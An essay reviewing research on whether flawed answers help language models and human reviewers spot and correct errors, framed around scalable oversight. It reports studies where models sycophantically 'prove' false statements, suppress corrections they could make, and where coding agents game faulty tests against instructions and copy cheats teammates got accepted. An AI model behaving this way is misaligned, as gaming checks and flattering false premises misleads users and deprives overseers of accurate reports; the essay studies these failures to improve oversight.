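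Wu and Yao varied the candidate answer to see how much it mattered. In maths, "2025" worked about as well as "1". On GPQA-Diamond, an option known to be false worked about as well as a random one. Supplying the true answer, again without saying it was true, improved accuracy markedly on all three benchmarks.

They take this as evidence that models find verifying easier than solving. A model that simply favours whatever answer it is shown would also do better with the true answer, but it should do worse with a false one, and these models didn't. Together, the two results suggest that the models can tell right candidates from wrong ones. They also give some reason to doubt that error itself stimulates good work, because the models did best when the candidate they checked was correct.

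Checking a wrong answer first sometimes made the model fail problems it had solved when asked directly, including two from GSM8K. In one, repairs increase a house's value by 150%. The model rejected the "1" it was given to check, but then took the phrase to mean that the house was now worth 150% of its purchase price, and missed the correct profit of $70,000. In the other, someone eats a three-egg omelette every day. The model multiplied by three twice and answered 21 dozen eggs instead of 7.

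In these cases the model correctly rejected the candidate but failed afterwards, so the third assumption did not hold. Wu and Yao found such reversals more often in smaller models, perhaps because the extra instruction distracts them from a simpler method. Where reliability matters, they suggest accepting an answer only if direct asking and Verification-First both produce it.

In the coding tasks, the candidate was the model's own earlier answer, which was often right. Qwen2.5 14B solved 91.5% of the HumanEval programming problems on its first attempt and 96.9% after verifying that attempt. On MBPP, another programming benchmark, it went from 70.0% to 74.8%. On the harder level of API-Bank, where a model has to write the correct request to a software tool, accuracy rose more, from 49.8% to 72.6%.

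To control for extra computation in these experiments, Wu and Yao let the model answer twice independently and gave it credit if either answer was right. This is a demanding control, because nobody could do this in practice without knowing the solution. The single answer after verification still did better in six of the eight comparisons across two models and four benchmarks. But these experiments tested ordinary review of a draft, and most of the HumanEval drafts were already correct.

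### When the wrong answer comes with reasoning

An overseer would normally show a reviewer a plausible answer with an argument attached, not a bare "1". In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested that case with 11 models on eight reasoning tasks. They gave each model wrong solutions written by capable models, told it to check each solution step by step and give a verdict, and then asked it to write a correct solution. They used only problems that the source models had answered both correctly and incorrectly, so none were trivial or hopeless.

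Most models did worse when they checked a wrong answer first than when they were asked directly, typically by 10 to 20 percentage points. On 10 problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy fell from 51.9% to 17.5%. The strongest models lost much less. Across four sets of competition problems, GPT-5's results ranged from a gain of about 1 point to a loss of about 6, and Gemini 3 Pro lost between 0 and 4.

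Seeing a wrong answer led models to accept it, and also made the new solutions they wrote more similar to it in structure. In the Game of 24, players combine four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. Researchers can draw each solution as a tree and measure how similar two solutions are by counting the changes needed to turn one tree into the other. By this measure, models' solutions were closer to a wrong attempt when they had seen it first than when they were asked directly.

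The problem generally persisted even when the models were told that the draft was wrong or correctly judged it to be wrong themselves. In the AIME runs where GPT-OSS-20B correctly judged the draft to be wrong, it still solved only 28.5% of the problems. NVIDIA's Nemotron models recovered better. On some tasks, they did better after correctly rejecting a draft than when asked directly, although that comparison leaves out every run in which they failed to reject it.

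Cheng and colleagues also trained GPT-OSS-20B to start over whenever it judged a draft wrong. Its accuracy on the AIME problems with a wrong draft rose from 17.5% to 40.6%, which was still lower than when it was asked directly. It also became worse at using correct drafts.

These results seem to contradict Wu and Yao's, but the experiments used different models, problems and, most importantly, candidate answers. The comparison on GPQA-Diamond is the most informative because both teams used it. A false option by itself did little harm in Wu and Yao's experiment, whereas a wrong worked solution cut Qwen3-32B's score from 57.6% to 34.2% on the subset that Cheng and colleagues selected. This is probably because a model can reuse the steps in a worked solution, while a bare answer such as "Option B" has no steps to reuse. That would also explain why the iterated version of Verification-First does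 better when it discards the reasoning.

This result is uncomfortable for oversight because a critic would need to examine realistic flawed answers, and these tend to make the correction worse. The arbitrary answers that seem to help are useless for a critic to examine.

### The error, the instruction or the extra work?

With Verification-First, the model sees a wrong answer, is told to check it, and writes more before giving its own answer. Any of these changes could produce the gain.

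A wrong answer doesn't seem to help without an instruction to check it. *Unspoken Hints* (Marioriyad, Adim and colleagues, 2025) added answers to maths problems and attributed them to a professor or a leak, without asking the model to verify them. On a harder version of GSM8K, wrong answers lowered Gemini 2 Flash's accuracy from 68.0% to 45.0% and GPT-4o's from 67.7% to 58.2%. On MATH500, Gemini 2 Flash lost about 5 points and GPT-4o gained 1. The appeal to authority makes this a harsh test. In a milder one, Wu and Yao found that their iterated version, which asks for a check, worked better than a method that lists the model's earlier answers as hints without saying what to do with them.

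The prompt may not need a wrong answer, however. If the benefit comes from writing down the conditions a valid answer must satisfy, the prompt could ask for those conditions directly. *Constraint-First Reasoning* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method in which the model lists the conditions and then solves the problem with the list in view. The paper compares this method with other prompts on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, using 90 AIME problems from three years and four runs of each. None of the prompts includes a wrong answer.

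| Prompt | Average accuracy on AIME 2024–2026 |
|---|---|
| Direct asking | 85.0% |
| Reminder to respect constraints in the final answer | 88.3% |
| List the constraints first | 90.0% |
| Longer reasoning, with no other change | 90.9% |
| Make a plan first | 90.8% |
| Full constraint-first method, applied selectively | 93.3% |

Simply having the model reason for longer, with about 53% more output, worked as well as having it list the constraints. Verification-First added nearly as much output on GSM8K (46%), so extra length alone could plausibly explain much of Wu and Yao's single-round improvement.

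The differences between the better prompts are probably too small to interpret. Ma and colleagues applied their full method to 83 of the 90 problems and used direct asking for the other seven. When they applied the full method to all 90, average accuracy was lower, at 89.6%. The seven problems could explain the whole gap only if direct asking did better on about half of them, so at least some of it is likely to be noise.

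There is also evidence that the gains don't come only from extra computation. Wu and Yao's iterated version beat majority voting under a limited budget, and on coding tasks their method beat two independent attempts. But in both cases the model was mostly checking its own answers, so neither result shows that an arbitrary wrong answer adds anything.

An experiment to separate these explanations would need to compare at least four prompts, using the same questions and the same amount of output: one that gives a wrong answer to check, one that gives a right answer to check, one that gives no answer but asks the model to list the problem's conditions, and one that only asks for longer reasoning. If the wrong answer led to better results than both prompts with no answer to check, the error itself would account for some of the gain. No independent team appears to have run this comparison or replicated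 the original gains.

A further control would vary when the model sees the proposed solution. *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model* (2026) includes a "commit-first" prompt, which tells the model to state its own answer before it uses a proposed solution. But the prompt already contains that solution, and Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that an instruction may not stop it from influencing the model. Sending the solution in a later message, after the model has answered, would be a cleaner control.

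### Wrong answers as examples

Researchers have also put wrong answers to other questions into prompts as examples, which the model doesn't have to check. This resembles the classroom studies of erroneous examples more than it resembles review. In *LLMs can implicitly learn from mistakes in-context*, Alazraki, Mozes and colleagues (2025) gave seven models eight worked maths problems before a new task. One version of the prompt showed only correct solutions. Another put a wrong solution, labelled as wrong, before each correct one, and a third also explained the mistake.

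The version with unexplained mistakes did best. It beat correct solutions alone in 85% of the combinations of model, dataset and task. On average it added 1.6 percentage points when models solved a new problem and 4.4 points when they repaired a wrong solution. It also made models better at judging whether a solution was right. The larger gain on repair is encouraging for getting better corrections, although the models had already been told that the solution was wrong.

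Alazraki and colleagues tested whether the longer prompt could explain the advantage of including mistakes. They added six more correct examples to the version without mistakes, which made the two prompts about equally long and gave the model new problems to learn from. The version with mistakes still did better in over 80% of comparisons. The test did not control for how much the model writes in its response.

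Explaining the mistakes did not help. Prompts with explanations did worse than those without them in 88% of comparisons and, on average, slightly worse than correct examples alone for solving new problems. In Alemdag and colleagues' meta-analysis, by contrast, human learners benefited more from erroneous examples when these came with explanations. Alazraki and colleagues suspect that the explanations constrain the models unnecessarily. Human graders rated the models' critiques almost the same whether the models had seen mistakes without explanations (0.98 out of 2) or with them (1.01). Critiques from models that had seen only correct solutions scored much lower, at 0.68.

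Some results differed greatly from the average. Cohere's Command R solved 77.6% of the problems in one arithmetic dataset after seeing only correct examples, but 70.1% after also seeing mistakes. Llama 3 70B's score for judging solutions to algebra problems fell from 66.6 to 56.6 on a 100-point scale.

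## When a model corrects an error and when it lets it pass

Language models often carry on as if an error weren't there, even when they would correct the same error in other circumstances, so the argument's second premise, that meeting an error prompts checking, doesn't always hold. Models are most likely to correct an error when they could have solved the problem themselves, when the error is in someone else's work, when the prompt leaves room for an objection, and when nothing suggests that others have accepted the error.

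### The same error in two places

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) presents models with the same error in two places. In one version, the user's message contains the question and a wrong answer, such as 1 + 1 = 3. In the other, the user only asks the question, and Tsui writes the wrong answer into the model's own reply, which the model then continues. If a model corrects the error in the user's message but not in its own reply, not knowing the answer can't be the reason.

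Tsui calls this gap the self-correction blind spot and measures it with a ratio:

blind spot = 1 − (share of errors corrected in the model's own reply) / (share corrected in the user's message)

An error counts as corrected if the model reaches the right final answer. If a model corrects 80% of errors in the user's message and 30% of the same errors in its own reply, its blind spot is 1 − 0.30 / 0.80 = 0.625, or 62.5%. A value of 0 means that the model corrects errors equally often in both places, and a negative value means that it does better on errors in its own reply. Because the blind spot depends only on the ratio of the two rates, a model that corrects just 8% and 3% also has a blind spot of 62.5%, though it corrects far fewer errors.

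Tsui tested 14 openly available models that do not reason at length before answering, and their blind spot averaged 64.5%. The tests used 286 trivial questions, 1,313 grade-school maths problems with errors planted by GPT-4.1, and 448 harder problems with real mistakes made by models. The table gives the average share of errors corrected.

| Where the error appeared | Trivial questions | Grade-school maths | Harder maths |
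|---|---|---|---|
| In the user's message | 91.0% | 88.1% | 62.0% |
| In the model's own reply | 49.9% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| In the model's own reply, followed by "Wait" | 95.7% | 79.6% | 50.4% |

Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. The models could evidently correct most of these errors but didn't start doing so on their own.

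But "Wait" also hints that something is wrong. On about half of the trivial questions, such as which of two numbers is smaller, that hint is enough to work out the right answer. Every answer in the test was wrong, so the results don't show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right answer.

The gap resembles people's tendency to judge arguments more harshly when they believe someone else made them, but the cause may be different. A model starts a new reply when the error is in the user's message, but has to interrupt itself when the error is in its own reply. Tsui acknowledges that the experiment can't separate the effect of authorship from that of position. Either explanation is a reason for a review process to put the answer in a new message rather than ask the model to continue from it.

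### Why the blind spot arises

Tsui's explanation is that training data rarely includes examples of someone making a mistake and recovering from it. Developers train models on collections of example answers, and the people who write or choose those answers prefer polished ones. Tsui counted words such as "Wait", "However" and "Hold on" in these collections. In five ordinary collections, the median answer contained none, and at least 95% of answers contained no more than one. In two large collections written by reasoning models, the median answer contained 30 and 170 such words, respectively.

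To test this explanation, Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from one of the collections written by reasoning models. The blind spot shrank by 76.0%. On the grade-school problems, the model now corrected 36.3% of errors in its own reply, up from 1.9%. Its correction rate for errors in the user's message fell from 65.2% to 55.6%, so a little of the improvement in the ratio comes from a smaller denominator. Over 98% of the training examples were unrelated to maths, which suggests that the model learned a habit of rechecking rather than more maths.

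Tsui also compared the internal activity of two small models just after an error in the user's message and just after the same error in their own reply. The average difference gives a direction in each model's internal state. Pushing Llama 3.1 8B along this direction, towards the state associated with a user's error, raised its correction rate on the grade-school problems from 1.9% to 25.8%. An equally strong push in a random direction had no effect. Adding "Wait" hardly moved the model along this direction, so the word seems to work in some other way.

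*Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (Petrova and Vejsiu, 2026) offers a mathematical explanation instead. A model's internal state changes with each word it writes, and an error disturbs that state. At each step *t*, a matrix *J*ₜ describes how a small disturbance carries over to the next step. The product of these matrices, *F*, describes how the disturbance changes over the whole answer. The spectral radius of *F*, written ρ, is the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. If ρ is below 1, repeatedly applying *F* makes any disturbance die away, and if ρ is above 1, some disturbances grow.

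Their main theorem is that a model has a blind spot exactly when ρ ≥ 1. The idea is that an error which grows comes to shape everything the model writes afterwards, including its judgement of the error. A second theorem concerns words such as "Wait". It assigns each word a strength κ between 0 and 1, and holds that the word restores correction exactly when

κ > (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ).

The two theorems conflict. When ρ is 0.5, the word needs a strength above 1/3, but under the first theorem such a model has no blind spot to remove. The threshold is 0 when ρ is 1 and −0.2 when ρ is 1.5. So wherever a blind spot exists, any word with any effect should remove it, which would leave no reason for "But" to work less well than "Wait". The proof of the second theorem also derives that κ must be below the threshold, then concludes that it must be above it.

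A more basic problem is that the theory doesn't fit the experiment it is supposed to explain. Petrova and Vejsiu treat the user's error as fixed text and the model's error as a disturbance that arises while the model writes, but Tsui wrote both errors and used the same text for each. Petrova and Vejsiu report that their predictions match measured blind spots to within about 3%, but a close match doesn't correct the flaws in the theorems. The explanation from training data has better support, because changing the data changed the behaviour.

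### Reasoning models and natural errors

In 2023, Huang, Chen and colleagues reported that language models could not reliably correct their own reasoning without outside help, and that trying sometimes made them less accurate. That was a fair description of models that had mostly learned to imitate finished answers. Developers now train reasoning models to work through a problem at length before answering, and these models often question their own steps.

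Tsui found that reasoning models had a small blind spot, and sometimes a negative one. Qwen3-32B gives the clearest comparison because users can switch its reasoning mode on and off. It corrected an average of 4.5% of the errors in its own reply with the mode off and 89.4% with it on. Adding "Wait" with the mode off raised the rate to 79.3%. The 2023 finding therefore mostly no longer holds for mistakes that a model can fix.

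Models have much more trouble correcting their natural errors. Tsui showed three small models mistakes they had made and failed to notice, presented as a user's work. The models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of these mistakes, depending on the model and the set of questions. They had 7 to 8 billion parameters and did not use extended reasoning, so a current model would probably do better.

This rate is much lower than the 62% to 91% for errors in the user's message in the main experiment because a model's natural errors are concentrated in problems that it finds hard, while someone can insert an error into a problem that it finds easy. Calling the answer someone else's doesn't make the hard problems easier. Tsui treats the 4.3% to 10.8% as a lower bound on the share of its own errors that a model knew enough to catch. The model might also have answered some of these problems correctly if it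 had just tried them again.

The practical benefit at these rates is small. If a model is right 80% of the time and corrects 10% of its errors when they are presented as someone else's, its accuracy rises to 82%. Changing 2.5% of its right answers to wrong ones would cancel the gain.

### When the task leaves no room for a correction

Reviewers of AI output usually know they should look for errors, but in ordinary use an error is more likely to appear inside a request for something else. In *Knowing but Not Correcting*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to help write 300 requests that each contain a false claim. One asks for the key features of Tesla's Model S "when it first launched in 2008", though Tesla launched the car in 2012. DeepSeek-V3.2 pointed out the wrong date. When the same request came from someone writing a literature review who wanted formal prose, a particular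 file format and nothing beyond what they had outlined, the model presented the 2008 launch as fact.

Chen and colleagues call this correction suppression. They sent each request to eight models, first by itself and then in up to ten versions with routine instructions around it.

| Model | Corrected the bare request | Corrected every routine version | Suppression rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 96.3% | 10.0% | 89.6% |
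| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 93.7% | 15.0% | 84.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.0% | 13.7% | 82.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 92.0% | 17.3% | 81.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.3% | 50.7% | 47.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 97.0% | 52.3% | 46.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0% | 68.3% | 31.0% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 98.7% | 79.7% | 19.3% |

The suppression rate is the share of claims that a model corrected in the bare request but accepted in at least one routine version. Because one acceptance is enough to count, the rate makes the problem look worse than it would be on a single request. A model that accepts a false claim 20% of the time has about an 89% chance of accepting it at least once in ten independent tries (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

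A separate test that compared particular wordings found lower rates. GPT-5.1 stated the false claim as fact in response to 0.7% of bare requests and 30.0% of requests with the full set of routine instructions. The rate rose from 1.3% to 58.3% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 0% to 4.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These effects are still large, except for Claude's.

The results from the bare requests give the second premise some support. Models corrected 80% to 99% of the false claims, even though they weren't asked whether the claims were true. So an error can prompt a correction without the model being asked to check, as long as the request allows a correction.

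Chen and colleagues added the routine instructions one at a time to see which suppressed corrections. Discouraging extra comments had the largest effect, raising the share of false claims stated as fact by 10.1 percentage points on average. A length limit added 8.9 points, while a sentence about who the user was and why they were asking added only 0.4. Gemini 3 Flash accepted 39.5% of the claims under a 3,000-word limit and 14.7% with no limit, so lack of space was not the whole problem.

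Stronger wording led to more acceptance of false claims, up to a point. With an instruction to state everything as fact without caveats, GPT-5.1 accepted 90.0% of the false claims. With a stronger prompt to ignore safety guidelines and not question the premise, the figure fell to 38.0%. Chen and colleagues suggest that such a blatant instruction triggers the model's safety training.

They also argue that models recognise the error even when they let it pass. In Qwen3.5-9B, the internal representation of the false claim was nearly the same whether or not the model went on to correct it, as was a measure of how unexpected the words were to the model. But the words of the claim were identical in both cases, so the measurements would probably have matched closely for a true claim as well. The model's corrections of the same claims in the bare requests are better evidence that it knew they were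 false.

Adding an instruction to check facts doesn't fully solve the problem. Chen and colleagues tried this with 134 claims that Qwen3.5-9B had corrected when they were presented alone but accepted when they were part of a routine request. With the added instruction, the model corrected 20.5% of them. The same instruction didn't help Llama 3.1 8B, which corrected 39.6% without it and 38.1% with it. Directly altering Qwen's internal state raised its correction rate to 58.2%, but its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning fell from 77.6% to 61.0%.

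An overseer who wants a reviewer model to find an error should make finding it the task. If the model is asked to summarise a flawed report in 50 words and in a fixed format, those instructions in effect rule out mentioning the flaw.

### False statements that a user wants proved

A sycophantic model should be less likely to object to a false statement when a user asks for a proof of it, because the request suggests that the user believes it. *BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) tested this with 504 problems from mathematics competitions held in 2025. A language model altered each problem into a plausible but false statement, and a former medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad checked the result. One original problem asks for the difference between the largest and smallest possible areas of a hexagon. The altered version asks for a proof that the difference is 40,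 which is wrong.

All ten models often "proved" such statements, with rates ranging from 29.0% for GPT-5 to 70.2% for DeepSeek-V3.1. A panel of model judgements classified the responses and agreed with human labels 95% of the time.

Petrov and colleagues call every such proof sycophantic, but a model may produce one because it can't tell that the statement is false. Asking the model neutrally whether each statement is true would separate the two explanations. The results don't include that test, but they do compare problems whose original version the model solved with problems it didn't. On the problems that called for a proof, GPT-5 "proved" 47.7% of the false statements when it had failed the original and 21.5% when it had solved it. Lack of ability therefore explains many of the false proofs but not all of them, since the model still produced some on problems it could solve.

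More recent results on research mathematics suggest that a model's willingness to object depends on more than its ability. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes a test called BrokenArXiv, in which models are asked to prove statements taken from the abstracts of new papers and altered to make them false. A model passes if it identifies the statement as false or admits that it can't prove it. The table compares results on this test with scores on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO).

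| Model | USAMO 2026 | Did not claim to prove the false research statement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.2% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2% | 37.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 74.4% | 16.2% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 60.7% | 14.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0% | 4.5% |

GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 scored fairly close together on research questions with a definite answer, at 67.0% and 74.1%, but GPT-5.5 avoided false proofs almost twice as often. OpenAI probably changed how readily the model objects as well as how much mathematics it can do. These figures are from May 2026, and developers have released stronger models since.

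Whether a model accepts an error also depends on who appears to have made it. Petrov and colleagues asked models to invent a theorem, replaced each model's reply with a false statement, and then asked the model to prove "its" theorem. Models accepted false statements up to 15.6 percentage points more often than when the user supplied them. Several of these were reasoning models, so extended reasoning doesn't remove every disadvantage of treating an error as one's own. The setting differs from Tsui's, though, because the model wasn't interrupting itself and the user had just asked for a proof.

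Telling models to check that a problem is correct before solving it helped, lowering DeepSeek-V3.1's rate of false proofs by 34.1 percentage points, or about half. This instruction worked better than the one Chen and colleagues tried, probably because nothing else in the prompt discouraged the model from objecting. It is similar to Verification-First, except that the model checks the question instead of an answer.

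However, most of the improvement came from responses in which the model proved the true version of the statement without pointing out the error. That is a correction but not a critique. A user who skims the reply may go on believing the false statement, and an overseer won't learn what was wrong with it.

Training helped less than prompting. Petrov and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on about 13,000 examples, mostly good responses to false statements, and its rate of false proofs fell only from 55.6% to 51.0%. Prompting the same model to repeatedly check and revise its own proofs, without training, lowered the rate to 43.1%. When models instead wrote four responses and chose the one they judged best, they often chose a false proof even though another response had avoided giving one, so their judgement of finished answers was part of the problem.

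### Copying a mistake that others accepted

A flawed answer can also serve as an example to follow. Vaid (2026) studied this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* by giving programming problems to AI agents, which are models that use tools and act over many steps. Each problem came with a test whose expected answer was wrong, so correct code always failed it. Agents had instructions to report any problem they couldn't complete as specified and not to write code specially to pass the tests. Making the faulty test pass anyway counted as cheating.

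Most of the experiments used one model, gpt-5.6-luna. Working alone, it cheated 7% of the time. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code, with each piece marked as accepted or rejected. When the record contained a cheat marked as accepted, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work.

This case shows what can happen when a flawed answer enters a model's prompt without a request to criticise it. It isn't quite a failure to notice an error, because nobody had asked the agents to review their teammates' code, and the cheat achieved something that honest work couldn't.

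In one experiment, 96% of agents copied a cheat marked as accepted, but only 68% did so when the record also showed that an audit had reversed the decision and penalised the cheat's author. Vaid suggests that agents treat acceptance as permission, and they often cited the acceptance in their written reasoning.

Rejecting cheats only partly protected against further cheating. When another AI agent reviewed the code, it rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw them also cheated. The rejected code still showed them how to pass the test. In the experiments by Alazraki and colleagues, examples labelled as wrong usually helped, but a correct solution followed each one. Vaid's agents had no honest solution that passed.

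How much a flawed example spreads also depends on who wrote it. In one experiment, agents copied other agents' real cheats in 48 of 84 cases, but copied artificial cheats written by Vaid in only 11 of 84. A test that used only the artificial cheats would have greatly underestimated how often agents copy real ones.

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. A note admitting that the test was faulty cut gpt-4.1's cheating from 86% to 44%, but gpt-5.6-luna's only from 95% to 81%.

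Cheating spread through larger groups even without acceptance labels. Vaid arranged agents in networks of 256, gave each agent six neighbours whose code it could see, and planted one cheat. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the others 2%. In this setting, the cheating did not carry over to a second problem, on which all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

An explicit criticism worked better than a bare verdict, provided it came early. In one experiment without acceptance labels, 54 of 84 agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat. When an honest agent named the faulty test and the rule in the team's chat, only 18 of 84 cheated. In another experiment, a single warning reduced the number of cheating agents from 61 of 80 to 12, and a second warning reduced it to 2. But once the cheat was labelled as accepted in the record, 82% of agents cheated despite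 a warning, compared with 20% of those who saw the same warning beside an unlabelled cheat.

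## How human reviewers respond to flawed AI output

Human reviewers miss most carefully hidden flaws, even when their only task is to find errors. Their success depends on the kind of flaw and on what they see before they reach their own judgment.

### Summaries with a hidden flaw

In 2022, Saunders and colleagues asked paid labelers to write as many different criticisms of summaries as they could think of. Each question asked for a summary of one aspect of a story, an encyclopedia entry or a web article. Each question had three summaries: one by a model, one that a labeler had written honestly, and one that the same labeler had written to mislead. Some labelers critiqued the summaries alone, while others also saw up to eight critiques from the model, which they could adopt with a click, edit or ignore.

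The misleading summaries had to be clearly wrong, but in a way that would take a reader a long time to notice. A writer might contradict a passage that was hard to find, or leave out an important detail that was easy to overlook. The writer then recorded the criticism the summary deserved.

Reviewers who saw the model's critiques wrote about 50% more criticisms. They found fault with 78% of the model's summaries, compared with 54% for reviewers working alone, and rated the summaries 4.9 out of 7 on average instead of 5.6. But these figures can't show whether the reviewers had become more perceptive or just easier to persuade, because someone who accepts a false objection also writes an extra criticism and gives a lower rating.

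The record of each planted flaw helps distinguish between these explanations. The people who wrote the misleading summaries checked whether reviewers had found the flaw and judged whether each of the reviewers' other criticisms was valid.

| | Working alone | With the model's critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Found the planted flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Share of criticisms judged valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid criticisms per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |

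The help let reviewers find many more planted flaws, though they still missed more than half. Their precision hardly fell, but because they wrote more criticisms, they also made more false objections, roughly 0.39 per summary instead of 0.23.

Reviewers who saw the model's critiques seem to have searched less for flaws themselves. They adopted about as many of its critiques as unaided reviewers wrote in total, and edited only 15% of them. Since they finished with only about 50% more critiques than unaided reviewers, they must have written roughly half as many of their own. Some of the critiques they adopted probably made points they would otherwise have found themselves.

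The 27% figure is a poor guide to how often people miss ordinary errors, because the writers had made these flaws hard to find. The summaries were also fairly easy to check, taking up to about ten minutes each, so the results may not carry over to work that people struggle to judge at all. The experiment shows that critiques help people find flaws. It did not test whether a flawed summary helps people produce a better one, because nobody compared reviewers of a misleading summary with people who had only the original text and the question.

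### Recognising a bad answer without explaining it

Saunders and colleagues also measured how much better models were at recognising bad answers than at explaining what was wrong with them.

Researchers had a model write two answers to the same question and compared three ways of choosing between them. Choosing at random showed how good the model's answers were without any selection. To test the model's judgement, they chose the answer that it scored as less likely to contain a flaw. To test its critiques, they had it criticise both answers, asked a person how valid and serious each criticism was, and chose the answer with the less serious problem.

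If the model's judgement picks better answers than its critiques do, the critiques leave out something that the model can detect. With two answers, even a perfect judge picks the same one as random choice half the time, which counts as a draw, and wins the other half. Its win rate against random choice is therefore at most 75%, or 1 − 1/(2*N*) with *N* = 2.

Models were better at judging summaries than at critiquing them, and the gap stayed about the same as models became more capable. They were also better at judging answers on a logic task, but better at critiquing them on addition and multiple-choice reading questions. The method favours critiques, because a person checks them while nobody checks the model's flaw scores. A gap in favour of judgement is therefore more notable, but it doesn't prove that the model had identified a particular flaw. Saunders and colleagues suggest that a model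 might recognise the writing style of someone who often makes mistakes.

The largest model's flaw score distinguished the misleading summaries from honest ones better than a score based on its most convincing critique did. Letting the model choose from more critiques improved the critique-based score, but the gains appeared to level off before it matched the flaw score.

With similar amounts of computation, asking models to critique their answers before revising them had no clear advantage over just asking for revisions either. Larger models revised their summaries better with a critique than without one, but only when they selected the best of several critiques. Writing several revisions without critiques and selecting the best may have worked better still. These models were much weaker than current ones, and OpenAI later trained a dedicated critic for code, CriticGPT.

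### Which defects professionals notice

Some flaws are much harder to notice than others, even for people who review similar work in their jobs. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) planted eight defects in a data analysis and asked 20 professionals to review it without AI. The participants were split evenly among data scientists, designers, product managers and software engineers, all from one large technology company.

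The analysis examined which employees used Microsoft's Copilot assistant and whether using it was related to time spent on meetings and email. Participants first edited a plan for the analysis, then criticised a notebook, a document that combines code, results and commentary. They were told that the plan and the notebook were the work of an AI agent and were asked whether each was good.

| Planted defect | Participants who caught it, out of 20 |
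|---|---|
| The analysis excluded everyone who had not used Copilot | 14 |
| It measured adoption in only one way | 12 |
| It compared business units but not levels of seniority | 12 |
| It used a bar chart of correlations as the main visual for stakeholders | 8 |
| It treated any correlation above 0.3 as a conclusion | 5 |
| The chart's scale exaggerated differences between near-zero correlations | 3 |
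| The code did not do what the text beside it claimed | 0 |
| The write-up never said that it had found no relationship | 0 |

Readers could find the top five defects from the text alone, but to find the other three they had to compare a claim with the code or the results. For example, nobody pointed out that the commentary discussed only what a high or a negative correlation would have meant, when the actual correlations were about −0.005.

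The comparison is slightly unfair, because the five defects in the text appeared in both the plan and the notebook, while the other three appeared only in the notebook. But the pattern holds within the notebook, where participants caught the defects in the text in 28 of 100 possible cases and the other three in 3 of 60.

This pattern is discouraging for oversight. Reviewers can suggest another way to measure adoption without examining any results, but oversight also depends on people noticing when an AI system's conclusions don't match its evidence.

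Ma and colleagues don't report whether experts caught more of the planted defects. Their evidence on expertise comes from a separate task, in which the same people spent 30 minutes using an AI agent to build a model to predict which employees would leave a company. The data did not record who had left, as participants were told in the instructions. The agent tended to invent a label from measures such as working hours and then predict it from the same measures, so the impressive-looking accuracy of 90% or more meant almost nothing.

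Fifteen participants produced a trained model, and 11 of those models had this circular design. None of the 11 people noticed, including four whom the researchers classed as experts. Only two participants noticed or deliberately avoided the problem, and both were expert data scientists. Of the people who asked the agent to check its own work, two ended up with complete notebooks, and neither noticed the circularity.

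Experts averaged 51% on questions about the models they had built, compared with 22% for novices. But three of the eight experts scored zero, and the low scorers had left most of the work to the agent. So expertise seems to help mainly when people use it to examine the work.

With only 20 participants, the individual catch rates are very uncertain. If one reviewer in seven could spot a defect, all 20 would still miss it about 5% of the time. The participants came from one company and rated their own expertise, and one researcher decided which defects each person had caught. The study also didn't count false objections or include a comparison group that planned the analysis from scratch. The results suggest which kinds of defects people overlook, but not whether reviewing a flawed plan leads to a better one.

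### Criticising a draft instead of writing one

A video captioning study comes closer to such a comparison. In *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight*, Cen, Li and colleagues (2026) had people criticise a model's captions instead of writing their own. The errors in the captions occurred naturally. Models write fluent captions but often confuse left with right, invent objects or describe a moving camera as still.

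Experts first label features such as camera movement and shot size, and the model drafts a caption from those labels. An annotator watches the video and explains in a critique what is wrong or missing and how to fix it. The model then rewrites the caption using the critique. If the new caption is still wrong, the annotator revises the critique and the model tries again. This process took 1.0 to 1.4 rounds on average, depending on which aspect of the video the caption described.

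The rewriting step lets annotators quickly test their critiques. If they write only that the camera movement is wrong, the model may replace one mistake with another, and they can see the new mistake. A reviewer who only submits a score gets no such feedback.

Cen and colleagues compared the criticised captions with captions that crowdworkers had written from scratch. Both methods took about 15 minutes per video. The crowdworkers' captions averaged 110 words and a quality rating of 3.2 out of 5, while the criticised captions averaged 405 words and a rating of 5.0.

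This doesn't show that criticising beats writing, because the two groups were very different. The crowdworkers had no training and only a one-line instruction. The annotators were mostly professional video creators who had passed several exams, followed detailed guidelines and trained for weeks or months. They earned bonuses for accuracy, and reviewers earned bonuses for correcting their mistakes. The project's top annotators also helped to rate the captions. The model had written about 395 words before anyone criticised its draft, so it accounts for nearly all of the extra length. The rise in quality from 3.9 for the drafts to 5.0 for the finished captions is a better measure of the annotators' contribution.

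A fair comparison would need equally trained people in both groups, and raters who did not know which method had produced each caption.

Cen and colleagues tested more carefully what makes a critique useful. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to damage the experts' critiques in three ways: inserting a wrong correction, removing a necessary one, or keeping the complaint but deleting the fix. They then trained Qwen3-VL-8B separately on each version. The caption score in the table measures how closely the trained model's wording matched reference captions. The last column shows how often the model preferred a corrected caption to the original draft, where guessing would give 50%.

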